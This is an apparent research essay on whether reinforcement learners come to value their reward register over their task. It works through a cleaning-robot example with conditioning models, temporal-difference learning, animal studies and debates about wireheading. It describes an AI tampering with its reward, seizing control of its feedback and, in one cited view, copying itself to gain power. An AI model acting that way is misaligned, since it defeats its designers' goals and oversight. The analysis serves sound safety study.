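A robot that overwrites its register gives itself a larger reward, and unblocking by a larger reward is the only kind that every theory predicts. Suppose the robot values the task at 1 and the register at 0. It drops a can into the bin, and at the same moment its gripper touches an exposed wire, which puts 5 into the register. The robot expected 1, so the error is 4. If the two concepts are equally salient and share every error, each eventually gains 2, so the robot ends up valuing the task at 3 and the register at 2.

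In this example, the task keeps a higher value than the register because it started higher and each surprise raises both values equally. That lead disappears if the robot also cleans without tampering. The task alone then predicts a reward of 3 but brings only 1, so its value falls. The next time the robot tampers, the two together predict too little, and both values rise again. The only values that predict both rewards correctly are 1 for the task and 4 for the register. Ordinary cleaning helped remove value from a redundant register earlier in the argument, but here it helps the register gain all the value that tampering adds.

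The change is even faster if the robot touches the wire when it isn't thinking about cleaning. The register predicts no reward at that point, so its value is updated using the whole error of 5. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first accident raises the register's value from 0 to 1, the same as the task's, and a second raises it to 1.8. If the accident writes a million instead of 5, the first one raises the register's value to 200,000.

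This differs from a drug in Redish's model, because the robot can learn to expect 5. Once it does, the error is zero and the register's value stops rising. A robot could keep the error above zero indefinitely by editing its own updates, or by writing a larger number each time, since it would not yet expect the increase.

Finders-keepers therefore protects the task only until the first successful tampering, as its fifth premise implies. Leo Gao has argued that this makes wireheading likely in some circumstances. He distinguishes the trained agent, which may care about clean floors, from the learning algorithm, which strengthens whatever earned reward. People know that electrodes in the right part of the brain would be extremely rewarding, yet few want them. Gao argues that this is because the brain's reward system can't act on the possibility until someone tries it. Once someone does, the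 reward system changes the rest of their brain to want the electrodes to stay.

According to Gao, whether a robot reaches that point depends on how powerful its learning algorithm is, how easy tampering is, and which kinds of behaviour the algorithm tends to find first. A powerful algorithm that searches widely may find a short circuit that a weaker one never would. The agent's lack of interest in its register does little to prevent this.

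In his forum discussion of the button and the wire, Byrnes agreed that an agent that shorted the wire would become addicted and want to do it again. But he argued that the agent would decide whether to try it the first time based on the values it already had. Those values may count against shorting the wire, because doing so would destroy something the agent cares about and make the agent stop caring about it.

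The reader who had questioned Byrnes thought this protection was delicate. A simple agent might be satisfied with a video of the button, and a slightly cleverer one would want the real button. An even cleverer agent might work out that the wire mattered more, so designers would have to stop it at exactly the right point. Byrnes replied that an agent which keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video, because no reward would follow it. That is a good answer about the video but not about the wire, because prediction errors discourage substitutes that bring no reward, and short-circuiting the wire does bring reward.

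The two positions are compatible if Gao is right about agents that stumble on tampering and Byrnes is right about agents that consider it in advance. A robot that plans every movement and values a clean floor may never choose to touch the wire. But most learning algorithms also make an agent try actions it doesn't currently favour, since otherwise it might never find better ones. If such a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of shorting the wire by accident, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand days. Valuing a clean floor can lower that chance only if it also makes the robot keep its gripper away from the wire.

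## When the task and the reward come apart

Even if the cleaning robot never touches an exposed wire, its reward can differ from its task. For example, the observer might sneeze as rubbish lands in the bin and not press the button. The third premise of the finders-keepers argument, that the task concept predicts the reward almost perfectly, allows for a few such errors because random errors cancel out over time. But the register holds a 1 exactly when the reward is 1, so a robot thinking about the register could fully predict the errors that look random to one thinking about rubbish. Even rare errors might therefore move value from the task concept to the register concept.

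### Large gaps and small ones

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano doubted that limited exploration could lead an agent to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to favour pursuing reward over time.

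Byrnes replied that the reward may only have to match the task well at the start, while the agent is coming to want the task. By the time the agent could meet a case where the two differ, it might be smart enough to avoid it, just as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible only for some kinds of mismatch. If an AI could earn a huge reward by seizing control of the reward process, but the reward otherwise agrees with the task, the AI can avoid that one exception. It can't avoid small differences that turn up all the time. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

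Byrnes agreed that such differences favour reward if other things are equal, but said that other things may not be equal. For instance, regularisation could favour one policy even though another systematically earned slightly more. This is true, but regularisation doesn't favour the task in particular. In the earlier example, shrinking the values every night, which is a form of regularisation, moved value from the task to the register.

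Finnveden's distinction fits the robot well. It can keep its gripper away from wires, but it can't avoid the observer's lapses without giving up cleaning. Some lapses give it a reason to think about the observer. If he never sees the cans that land behind the sofa, and one can in ten lands there, a robot that moves the bin into view earns a reward of 1 per can instead of an average of 0.9.

If he sneezes at random, no behaviour except tampering earns more reward, so reward-seeking has no advantage under Christiano's argument. Learning from prediction errors can still shift value, because the register only needs to predict the reward better than the task does.

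### A cue that is always there

Psychologists have studied animals in a similar position. In *Stimulus selection in animal discrimination learning* (1968), Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price gave rats a cue, X, that always appeared with one of two other cues, A or B. For one group, the outcome always followed X with A and never followed X with B. For the other group, it followed each pair half the time. The outcome therefore followed X on half the trials in both groups.

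When the researchers later presented X alone, it affected the rats in the first group much less than those in the second. A and B had been better predictors than X for the first group, whereas X had been as good a predictor as any for the second. Psychologists call this the relative-validity effect. The task is like X because it is present whether or not the reward comes, and the register is like A.

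The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains the effect only if rewarded trials change strengths more than unrewarded trials do. If both change strengths at the same rate, X ends with a strength of about a third in both groups. If rewarded trials have twice the effect, X still ends at about a third in the first group but averages 0.44 in the second. The assumption is reasonable, since Rescorla found that when rats learn about food, strengths do change more on rewarded trials.

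Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, compared this effect directly with blocking. They trained three groups of 16 rats with sugar water. Two groups had the same arrangements as Wagner's. In the third, as in a blocking experiment, X's rewarded trials also included a cue that predicted sugar on its own. Over 20 sessions, all three groups had the same overall rate of reward.

The rats responded least to X when A and B showed which trials would bring sugar, and more when X was the blocked cue. The rule predicts the opposite, because a blocked cue should end with almost no strength. Jones and Pearce concluded that no choice of learning rates could produce both of their results.

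The register would be the blocked cue if cleaning always earned reward, but if only some cleaning earns reward and the register shows which, the task is in the position of X in Wagner's first group. The rats responded less to a cue in that position than to a blocked one, so the rule may overstate how well the task would keep its value.

An experiment by Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce helps to show what causes the damage. People learned which foods gave an imaginary patient a stomach ache. One food preceded a stomach ache only some of the time, and no other food predicted when. People rated it as highly as a blocked food that always preceded a stomach ache, and higher than a food eaten with others that did predict when the ache would come. An unreliable reward might therefore do the task little harm until the robot notices something that tracks the reward better.

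### What a missed press does

The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how quickly the robot's values could change. Suppose the robot bins a piece of rubbish on every trial, but the observer fails to press the button on a random fraction ε of trials. The task concept is active on every trial, and the register is active only when it holds a 1. Let *T* be the value of the task, *R* the value of the register and *η* the learning rate for both.

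- On a rewarded trial, the robot predicts *T* + *R* and receives 1. Both values change by *η*(1 − *T* − *R*).
- On a missed trial, it predicts *T* and receives 0. *T* changes by −*ηT*, and *R* stays the same.

Learning stops completely only when neither kind of trial produces an error. Missed trials require *T* to be 0, and rewarded trials require *T* + *R* to be 1, so the task must have a value of 0 and the register a value of 1. This holds even if the observer misses only one press in a thousand. When the task and the register always occurred together, any two values that added up to 1 produced no error.

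If *T* is 1, *R* is 0 and *η* is 0.1, a single missed press leaves *T* at 0.95 and *R* at 0.05 once the total has returned to 1, the same result as one night of shrinkage in the earlier example. But the nightly shrinkage also reduced the register's value, so the two values could only become equal, whereas a missed press reduces only the task's value, so the transfer continues until that value reaches 0.

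Averaged over both kinds of trial, the changes are

Δ*T* = *η*[(1 − ε)(1 − *T* − *R*) − ε*T*]

Δ*R* = *η*(1 − ε)(1 − *T* − *R*)

In these equations, the total returns quickly towards 1, at a rate of nearly 2*η* per trial. Value passes more slowly from the task to the register, at a rate of about *η*ε/2, because a fraction ε of trials are misses and each miss lowers the task's value by a fraction *η*/2. The gap between the values and their final levels therefore halves about every 1.4/(*η*ε) trials. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 140 trials if the observer misses one press in ten, and 1,400 if he misses one in a hundred.

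The table starts when the robot discovers the register. By then the task's estimated value has settled at the average reward, 1 − ε.

| Trials since the discovery | Task, ε = 0.1 | Register, ε = 0.1 | Task, ε = 0.01 | Register, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

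Either way, about 14 missed presses halve the task's value. A more careful observer just takes more trials to miss that many. If the robot bins 200 pieces of rubbish a day, an observer who misses one press in a hundred will miss about 14 in a week.

Blocking delays the transfer but does not prevent it. A robot that discovered the task and the register together would soon value each at about 0.5, and value would then pass to the register at the same slow rate. On these assumptions, learning about the task first delays the transfer by only about one halving time, which is roughly 130 trials for ε = 0.1 and 1,370 for ε = 0.01.

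In Kamin's alternating trials, rats that already feared the noise learned nothing measurable about the light, which is consistent with a delay of this kind. With half the trials unrewarded and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap would take about 36 trials to halve. Kamin stopped after 16, too soon to distinguish a delay from a permanent block.

### When the calculation applies

The calculation assumes a linear learner, which adds up the values of all active concepts. Animals sometimes behave as if they do this. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla rewarded two cues separately and then together. Responses to each cue weakened, as they should if the animals had expected a double reward. But a robot that treated "rubbish in the bin and a 1 in the register" as a new situation, distinct from either part, might not match the table.

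The transfer also requires continued training. If the designers switch off learning 100 trials after the robot discovers the register, and the observer misses one press in a hundred, the register's value stays at 0.05. Other settings change the speed of the transfer but not the final values. For example, if the register is a tenth as salient as the task, the halving time for ε = 0.1 rises from about 140 trials to about 830. The transfer also slows if missed rewards have less effect than received ones, as they seem to in rats.

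The assumption most likely to fail is that the robot represents the state of the register while it is predicting the reward. Knowing that it has a register isn't enough. If it thinks "there goes my register" whenever it drops a can, it has that thought on missed trials too, so the thought predicts the reward no better than the task does. The robot would need to think "the register will hold a 1 this time", but it may have no way of knowing that until the reward arrives, which could be too late. The sight of the observer's finger moving towards the button would come earlier and could take the register's place in the equations.

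Turner's reply to Christiano gives a reason to doubt that an agent would develop such a thought. An agent rewarded for turning right when a maze's exit is on the right has to distinguish exits from walls, so it develops features that describe the maze. It can choose the correct turn without a feature for the register. This argument works well when every correct turn earns a reward, but if the reward also depends on who is watching, the agent has a use for a feature that describes the watcher.

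### A richer idea of the task

The robot could also explain the missing rewards by refining its idea of the task. Suppose the observer misses rubbish only when it lands behind the sofa. The concept "binned where the observer can see" is then active on exactly the rewarded trials, so it predicts the reward as well as the register does. If the robot forms this concept before it discovers the register, the concept's value rises to 1 and no error remains, so the register is blocked. If it forms the concept and discovers the register at the same time, each ends with a value of 0.5.

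The richer concept helps even if it explains only some of the misses. If the observer misses one press in ten, and nine of every ten misses happen behind the sofa, only one trial in a hundred still has an unexplained miss, and the halving time rises from about 140 trials to about 1,400.

In this version, however, the original concept of rubbish in the bin loses all its value to the richer concept. It can keep its value if the robot instead learns an exception, such as "out of the observer's sight". The task can then stay at 1 while the exception falls to −1, so they add up to 0 whenever no press comes. If the robot discovers the exception and the register together, after the task has reached 0.9, the task ends at about 0.63, the register at 0.37 and the exception at −0.63. No error remains, so the task keeps that value. Cue B gave X some similar protection in Wagner's first group, because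 B could take some of the loss in value caused by the missing outcomes.

The designers wanted a clean floor, but with either refinement the robot predicts no reward from binning a can that nobody will see, so it may leave the can where it is. A robot with the exception would also have a reason to move the observer's chair.

Further refinements bring the concept closer to the reward channel. "Binned in view, while the observer is awake and the button is working" nearly describes a button press. Finnveden had allowed for this by counting as reward anything close enough to it to raise the same concerns. Refining the concept therefore protects the designers' goal only if the refinement stops while the concept is still mostly about rubbish.

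### The message and what it refers to

Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently advanced agent wouldn't have to wait for the observer to make mistakes. They explain why in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, using the example of a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. Designers have built an agent that sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it.

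All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which number its future rewards will match, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the reward written on the paper. This rules out the hypothesis that rewards match the box, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. In the calculation above, ε was 0 until the agent deliberately created a case in which the reward didn't match the task.

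The argument requires the agent to take both hypotheses seriously from the start and to lose little reward by running the test. Cohen later granted that an agent that had only played chess might not meet the first condition, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. But he expected agents that do useful work in the real world to need a model of things like computers and memory cells anyway.

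Turner had considered a similar agent, AIXI, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans to get the most reward. Turner accepted that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but only because it is defined to maximise reward. As far as he knew, no real agent trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

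Cohen answered this kind of objection with an example. Suppose an agent is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success in the new game, then work out what produces reward and do it. Cohen considers this the deliberate pursuit of reward, whatever the agent's deeper reasons. One critic replied that the deeper reasons matter. For example, a monk may correctly predict that a drug would be more rewarding than any meditation, but refuse it because it would change what he cares about.

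Cohen's example is convincing for agents that must discover their goal in each new task. The cleaning robot has always had the same job and can clean without consulting its reward, so the example doesn't show why it would start treating reward as its goal. The monk's refusal matters more than Cohen allows, because whether the robot would choose the register over a clean floor depends on what it wants for its own sake.

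The paper test shows only which number the agent will receive, not which number its designers cared about. An agent that treated rewards as fallible reports about the world could conclude that the paper had corrupted a report, and remove the paper. Observations can't refute that interpretation either. The agent in the example prefers the camera's number because its designers built it to maximise the number it receives.

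The robot's learning rule has the same preference built in. The robot may never think of holding up a piece of paper, and its values may give it no reason to try. But the rule computes every prediction error from the number in the register, so it can't discount a mistaken reward. When the observer sneezes and misses a can, the robot's world-model may correctly record that the can is in the bin and that the observer missed it, but the rule will still lower the value of putting it there.

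## The reward signal's place in time and in the causal chain

In Kamin's blocking experiments, a noise and a light came on together before a shock. The cleaning robot's cues come one after another. A can lands in the bin, the observer presses the button, and the register changes from 0 to 1. The can's landing also causes the button press and the register's change, whereas Kamin's noise didn't cause his light. These differences could make the register easier or harder to value than a blocked light, regardless of which cue the robot learned about first.

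### A number that arrives with the reward

Temporal-difference learning gives credit to what came just before a surprise. Suppose the can lands at one moment, the press comes at the next, and the reward arrives at a third, when the register changes to 1. The prediction error at the third moment changes the value of whatever the robot had in mind at the second. The number had not yet appeared at that point, so it gets no credit. A moment later the register returns to 0 and no more reward arrives. If the robot had somehow come to value the number at 0.3, it would now predict 0.3 and receive nothing, and the error of −0.3 would lower that value.

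This is the reasoning behind Byrnes's view that timing makes the reward signal a poor candidate for credit. In the comments on his post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he added that temporal-difference learning has this result by default if designers set it up properly. The condition matters because the register holds the number for an instant before the learning rule reads it. If the robot can sense its own memory during that instant, the number is the last thing it senses before the reward and can then gain value.

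A learning rule might also wait before it assigns credit. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about a television programme, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit to what he was thinking just before the punch, he would come to expect back pain whenever he thought about the programme. He believes the brain mostly avoids this mistake by attending to the punch before it updates anything. A robot built this way might attend to the register whenever it received an unexpected number, and it would then assign the credit to the register.

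### When the added cue comes earlier

The order of two cues in time can matter more than which one an animal learned about first. In *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987) trained rabbits to close their third eyelid in response to a half-second cue that ended in a mild shock near the eye. They then added another cue before the original one on every trial. For half the rabbits, the original cue was a tone and the added cue was a flashing light. For the other half, the cues were reversed.

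According to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the first cue should keep its strength and block the added one. Instead, the rabbits gradually stopped responding to the first cue when the researchers tested it alone. The table shows how often the rabbits responded to each cue in the second experiment, in which the added cue ended 0, 1 or 2 seconds before the first cue began.

| Gap between the cues | First cue, before the other was added | First cue, after 12 more days | Added cue, after 12 days |
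|---|---|---|---|
| No added cue | 93% | Above 90% | – |
| 0 seconds | 75% | 8% | 5% |
| 1 second | 83% | 49% | 37% |
| 2 seconds | 90% | 81% | 32% |

Three of the eight rabbits in the group with no gap had learned poorly to begin with, but the other five still fell from 92% to 13%.

The rabbits seldom responded to the added cue either, so it did not fully take over. When both cues came in their usual order, however, the rabbits responded on more than 90% of trials, mostly during the first cue. They may have learned to respond to the combination. Learning about the added cue was also partly blocked in an earlier experiment, so prior training still had some effect.

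Kehoe and colleagues explained the decline with Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's model, a forerunner of temporal-difference learning. The temporal-difference equation can illustrate the explanation, using a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a tone already has a strength of 1, and a light now comes on before the tone and stays on until the shock. When the tone starts, the rabbit's prediction jumps from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and raises the light's strength to 0.18. Just before the shock, the two cues' strengths add up to a prediction of 1.18. The shock is worth only 1, so each cue loses 0.036.

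On the next trial, the light gains strength again when the tone starts, while the tone only loses strength. The light is ahead after seven trials, and eventually it settles at 0.9 and the tone at 0.1. The light gains its strength from the tone and then competes with it. This predicts the decline in responding to the tone, but it also predicts strong responses to the light, which the rabbits didn't show.

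For the robot, the can corresponds to the light and the press to the tone, provided the robot still has the can in memory when the observer presses the button. With the same settings, the can ends with a value of 0.9 and the press with 0.1, whichever the robot learned about first. When two cues always start together, any two values that add up to 1 leave no prediction error, so the order of learning decides the values. Here the can comes before the press, so it must also correctly predict the press, and only one pair of values meets both conditions. Timing therefore favours the task over the press even without finders-keepers.

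Timing also weakens the earlier result about missed presses, in which the task eventually lost all its value. If the observer misses one press in ten, the can's value now settles at about 0.80 and the press's at about 0.20, because a can still predicts a press nine times out of ten. This assumes that the robot uses the same concept for the can from the landing until the press. If "a can has just landed" and "a can landed a moment ago" are separate concepts, the value of the first settles at 0.81. The press's value settles at 1, because at the moment of the press, only the press shows whether the reward is coming.

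The same effect could favour a reward-channel proxy that comes before the task. Suppose a lamp on the camera lights up when the observer starts watching, just before the robot drops each can, and stays on until the press. The lamp would then be in the same position as the rabbits' light and could take value from the can. The gap would have to be short, though, because a two-second gap almost eliminated the effect in rabbits.

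Designers can change when the reward arrives. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes pausing an AI as soon as it sends an email, scoring the email, and restarting the AI with the reward. The AI never sees a button or a frown, so he expects sending a good email to feel satisfying to it, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. The AI would then not learn to want the button press instead. Byrnes still thinks this is a bad plan, because he expects such an AI to want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

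### A plan to change the register

A plan to write a 1 into the register comes before any reward it produces, but it becomes an earlier cue, like the rabbits' light, only once the robot has carried it out. The tone and the shock followed the light 60 times a day, whereas no reward follows the plan if the robot considers it and drops it. By the time the plan has the light's advantage, the robot has already tampered successfully.

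The robot might also think about the plan while cleaning, shortly before it gets the reward for a can. If such thoughts came at random, they would predict reward no better than any other idle thought and would gain no special value. But if the robot regularly thought about the register just before it found a can, that thought could gain value, because it would get credit for the pleasant surprise of seeing the can.

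### Which way value flows

Animals can learn to respond to a cue that has never come before food or a shock. One way is second-order conditioning, described earlier, in which a rat learns to respond to a light because the light comes before a tone that the rat already connects with food.

Sensory preconditioning reverses the order of training. The rat first learns that a tone follows a light, when neither means anything to it, and then the tone is followed by food. When the rat later sees the light, it responds as though food were coming. No value could have passed to the light during the first stage, because the tone had none yet. The rat must have learned that the tone follows the light and used that knowledge later. The robot does something similar when it reads its wiring diagram.

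In both procedures, value passes from a later event to an earlier one. The register comes last in the robot's chain, so a valued task can't pass value to it this way. The task instead passes value to earlier events, such as seeing a can or carrying the bin into a room.

If an accident gave the register value, that value could spread back to everything the robot knew would lead to a 1, including the button and a command it had only read about. Knowing the wiring diagram may do no harm while the register is unattractive, but after one such accident the robot can use the diagram to find ways to get more 1s. The flavour experiments described earlier may be an exception to this spread from effects to causes, because the animals tasted both flavours at once.

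The register can also come before the task in the robot's thoughts. If it thinks "I need a 1 in the register, so I'll bin this can", the thought of the register could gain value from the can. The gain should be small if the robot has already seen the can, because it then expects to bin it.

Some agents might value the end of the causal chain from the start. In Byrnes's *Self-dialogue* (2025), an imagined pessimist describes someone who thinks about wispy clouds only to get cookies from a machine. If this person could hack the machine and take the cookies without bad consequences, they would do so and never think about clouds again. The person already likes cookies, so the example applies to a robot that found reward attractive before it learned the task, but it doesn't show that a robot without that attraction would acquire it.

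### Causes compete, but effects may not

Rats and rabbits may learn which event follows another without considering what caused it, but people often do consider causes, and this can affect whether one cue blocks another. *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models* (Waldmann and Holyoak, 1992) argued that possible causes of one effect compete, while several effects of one cause need not. If smoking already explains a patient's heart disease, there is less reason to blame coffee, but a fire that produces smoke can also produce heat.

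To test this, they asked people to imagine a bank's alarm system. Some people learned which buttons set off the alarm, and others learned which indicator lights showed that it was on. Everyone first learned about one reliable button or light and then saw another that always accompanied it. People rated the second button as less predictive than the first, but they rated the two lights about equally. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same result in both cases, since both groups had to predict the alarm from the cues.

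In *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, Shanks and Lopez (1996) objected that the two stories differed in other ways. In the story about buttons, two people in separate rooms happened to press their buttons at the same time, so the volunteers had little reason to think the buttons were connected. In three experiments of their own, Shanks and Lopez found that cues competed whether people were predicting effects from causes or causes from effects.

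An earlier experiment by Waldmann and Holyoak also found lower ratings for a redundant effect. People learned about the symptoms of an imaginary virus and gave low ratings to a symptom such as being underweight. Waldmann and Holyoak explained that people know many other causes of being underweight, and that these competed with the virus. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because most familiar effects have several possible causes.

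*Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning* (Waldmann, 2000) reports four later experiments in which competition again depended on whether the cues were causes or effects. Waldmann and Walker (2005) found that people distinguished causes from effects best when the task was undemanding and the causal story was convincing. People can therefore use causal order but don't always do so, and differences in the tasks and stories may explain some of the conflicting results.

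Doing the task leads to the number in the register, so the two are not rival causes. A robot that understood this could predict the reward from the task and still have no reason to doubt that the register mattered. It would learn that binning a can produces a press, a 1 in the register and perhaps a log entry, and none of these effects would make the others less real.

To decide whether coffee causes heart disease, a researcher can compare coffee drinkers with other people while holding smoking constant. An animal in an ordinary blocking experiment can't make the full comparison. It sees the same outcome after the first cue with or without the added cue, but it never sees the added cue alone, so it can't tell whether that cue would have been enough to produce the outcome. The robot's wiring diagram provides the missing case by showing that a 1 in the register would count as reward even if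 the bin were empty.

The same comparison could make the task look unimportant. If the register holds a 1, the reward is the same whether or not a can landed in the bin. The test that rules out coffee as a cause would therefore rule out the can too, even though the can does affect the reward through the register. A careful reasoner would still count the task as a cause but recognise that the register's value determines the reward. So a robot that understands causes loses any protection that came from not knowing how its reward worked.

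### Whether causes add up

People may also block a cue by reasoning about how causes combine. Suppose someone learns that two foods that each cause an allergic reaction cause a stronger one when eaten together. Later, shrimp causes an ordinary reaction, and shrimp with rice causes the same one. The person can conclude that rice is harmless, because otherwise the reaction would have been stronger. Someone who hadn't learned that the effects add up couldn't tell whether the rice was harmless.

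Tom Beckers and colleagues reported in 2006 that blocking in rats also depended on whether earlier training had suggested that the effects of causes add up. They took this as evidence of something like causal reasoning in rats. But Beckers later failed more than once to obtain blocking at all, which makes it harder to know how far this result generalizes.

Evidence from people is also mixed. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, asked 600 people in three experiments to predict allergic reactions to foods. Some trials came after training with the rule about adding and others did not. In the first experiment, blocking was reliable only in the group that had learned the rule, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.136). In the other two experiments, both kinds of training produced strong blocking.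 The difference between them was not quite significant in the second experiment (p = 0.056) and had disappeared in the third (p = 0.924). So the rule may strengthen blocking a little, but people seem to show blocking without it.

The button press is how cleaning comes to be rewarded, not a second source of reward, so cleaning brings a reward of 1 whether or not the robot can see the press. A robot that expected causes to add up might look for a reward of 2 when the press was visible and, finding only 1, wrongly conclude that the press was worth nothing. An agent that reasons about its own training would notice this mistake, so its beliefs about the button would not be blocked, though its values might still be.

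### Reading about cocaine

Byrnes uses himself as an example of how someone can know about a reward without much wanting it. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to taking it. Reading neuroscience papers about how cocaine acts on the brain has not changed this.

The example is persuasive about addiction but less so about the first dose. Everyone who became addicted to cocaine agreed to take it before they knew from experience what it was like. They may have been curious, wanted to please their friends, or heard that it felt wonderful and already liked feeling wonderful. What they knew about the drug made it attractive by connecting it to something they already wanted. The robot could likewise try the register out of curiosity, or because it valued high scores of other kinds.

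In the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reader gave another reason why cocaine might be a misleading example. People may care about the real world because evolution made them that way, and reinforcement learning within a lifetime would not have been enough. An AI without such a history might find the drug more tempting. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through innate rewards, such as those that make us afraid of heights, and that reinforcement learning doesn't imply that he should want cocaine. This shows that a reinforcement learner can refuse a rewarding drug, but whether an artificial one would refuse depends on what else its training had taught it to want.

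An agent's understanding also makes its first reward from tampering more dangerous. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes notes that one delicious meal is enough to make him return to a restaurant, and that he can book a table and work out which bus to take without further practice. Similarly, a robot that understood its own memory would need very few rewards from tampering before it could plan skilfully to get more.

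Sometimes an animal doesn't need even one such experience. Rats that are short of salt will seek out a salty taste they used to dislike, even before they could have learned that it helps. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains this by separating two steps. One part of the brain predicts that a plan will lead to salt, and another raises the plan's value because the body needs salt. The rat has to learn only that the plan leads to salt, since its brain already treats salt as valuable when the body lacks it.

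This suggests the strongest case that understanding alone can create a want. Suppose the robot's planner treats the number in the register as one more fact about the world, predicts it for each plan, and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. It predicts 1 for cleaning and, once the robot has read its wiring diagram, 1,000,000 for writing to memory. The robot then immediately chooses to write to memory, without any new reward, prediction error or accident. Cocaine is a poor comparison for this robot, because Byrnes doesn't choose his plans by calculating how much dopamine they would release.

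Designers might have a good reason to build such a planner. If the observer announced that only glass would earn reward from tomorrow, the planner could start collecting glass immediately. A robot that had to learn new values from experience would first waste time on cans. But the ability to act on new information about reward would also let the planner act on what it knew about the register.

A planner can predict reward explicitly and still be protected by blocking. Suppose a robot's reward model predicts the reward of each plan by adding up learned weights for the concepts involved. If the robot learned the task first, rubbish in the bin has a weight of 1 and the number in the register has a weight of 0. The register's weight stays at 0 because the reward model also learns from prediction errors, and rubbish in the bin already predicts the reward without error. A plan to write a million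 to the register therefore has a predicted reward of 0, however well the robot understands its wiring.

This protection is fragile. If missed presses have given the register a weight of only 0.05, and the model multiplies that weight by the number stored there, an action that writes a million to the register scores 50,000. Timing may not protect the agent's first goals either. A value is learned from what came before the reward, but designers may train a reward model on the state that an action produces, in which the register already holds the number. One of the model's inputs would then predict reward perfectly, and the first missed press would begin to shift weight towards it.

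Designers could test for the more dangerous kind of planner by announcing a new scoring rule and watching what the robot does before it receives any reward under that rule. If it switches to glass immediately, it may be choosing plans based on what it understands about reward. But it may instead value doing what the observer asks, so the designers would need to repeat the test with a rule that the robot discovered itself and the observer never mentioned.

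## Whether early features hold off later ones in neural networks

In the calculations so far, the cleaning robot adds up the values of a few separate concepts. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its features, the patterns in its internal activity that affect its output, can overlap and change during training. But it still learns by gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) compares to the learning that Rescorla and Wagner described in animals. Turner's suggestion that an AI's early desire for diamonds could leave too little gradient for later interests to develop depends on this similarity.

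### How one feature starves another

Suppose a network predicts whether the robot will receive a reward. It adds up the evidence into a score called the logit, *f*, and converts the logit into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

Such networks usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the reward arrives. With *x*, *w* and *η* defined as for the linear predictor earlier, gradient descent changes a feature's weight on a rewarded trial by

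Δw = ηx(1 − p)

The prediction error is 1 − p, and all the features present share it.

| Logit | Probability of reward | Gradient for each feature present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

If the task feature has already raised the logit to 4 when the network first represents the register, the register feature gets a gradient of 0.018 instead of 0.5. It learns about 28 times more slowly than it would have at the start.

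But the gradient never reaches zero, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. A redundant feature therefore keeps gaining weight, though more and more slowly. If every trial includes both features and a reward, each step raises eᶠ + f by about 2η. The next table uses this to compare two networks with a step size of 0.1.

| Weight the register reaches | Steps if both features start at 0 | Steps if the task starts at 4 |
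|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 290 | 14,700 |
| 3 | 2,040 | 110,000 |

The two features gain equally at every step, so the task stays 4 ahead of the register throughout training, but its relative lead shrinks. When the register reaches 3, the task is at 7. In a linear learner that predicts the reward exactly, the register would stop gaining value. With a logistic output it only gains more slowly, so its total gain depends on when the designers stop training.

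In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a data set prevent a network from learning rarer features that are just as informative. In one example, they brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. A network that sorts these pictures by brightness makes few errors, which leaves little error signal for learning what a dog looks like.

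*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the idea a formal definition and a simpler demonstration. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When the crescents interlocked, the network drew a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the points slightly to open a narrow straight gap, the network used only each point's horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularisation methods did not change this, but a penalty on large logits did.

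Under the definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger would weaken the trained network's response to the second. If *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂\* is the network's final response to the second, this means

dz₂\* / d(s₁²) < 0

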